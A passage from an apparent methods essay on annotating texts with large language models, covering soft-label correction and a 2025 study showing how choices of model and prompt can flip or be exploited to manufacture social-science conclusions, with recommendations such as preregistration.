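The objection is right about the truth, but the correction can still be useful because it estimates what these raters would have reported, under this rule, if they had read the whole corpus. That quantity is well defined even when the texts are ambiguous, provided that the researcher says who the raters were and how their labels were combined. If the researcher enters soft labels, the corrected total is the average share of raters who see the value, so the minority's readings still count.

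### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

A labelling error matters most when it changes the answer to the research question. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. It used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. It counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

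The best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. The models more often missed a real difference than produced a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and the framing of issues, which are closer to value labelling.

These figures don't mean that a third of published findings are false. Error rates approached 70% for hypotheses near the usual threshold for statistical significance, where a slight change in the data can change whether a result is significant. A second team of human coders would also reverse some of those conclusions, so we can't attribute the full 31% to the models without a human baseline. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

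The tests of deliberate manipulation are more worrying. By choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect and hidden the real effect in 98.1% of the others. The number of combinations explains part of this, since 60 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time. In 68.3% of cases with a real difference, some combination gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The number of combinations explains this less well. It probably requires labelling errors that differ systematically between the groups being compared.

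Even a small difference of this kind can mislead. Suppose loyalty appears in 10% of posts in each of two forums, and a model finds 92.1% of the true cases in both. It wrongly marks 9.5% of the other posts in the first forum and 12% in the second, perhaps because people in the second talk more about sport. The model will then label 17.8% of all posts in the first forum and 20.0% in the second as containing loyalty. With 10,000 posts from each forum, this false difference is about four standard errors, so it would be statistically significant.

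This may also explain why Baumann and colleagues found no correlation between how well people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions about it. Even when people agree well on a concept, a model's errors can differ between the two groups. Differences in the models' labelling accuracy accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in the risk of wrong conclusions, and prompt design for less than 1%.

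Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept the false positive rate at around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Design-based supervised learning and a related method lowered false positives to the intended level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that increase comes from accounting for uncertainty properly, since uncorrected model labels make confidence intervals much narrower than they should be. Even 1,000 human labels on their own led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, often presumably because the sample was too small to detect a real difference.

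Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before seeing any results, and report every combination they try. Researchers could also check a result by running the whole analysis with several reasonable combinations of model and prompt. Piper and Pearman did part of this with two models and randomly varied prompts. If a difference in loyalty between two forums disappears under another reasonable prompt, the researcher should not report it as a finding about the forums until people have labelled a random sample from each.
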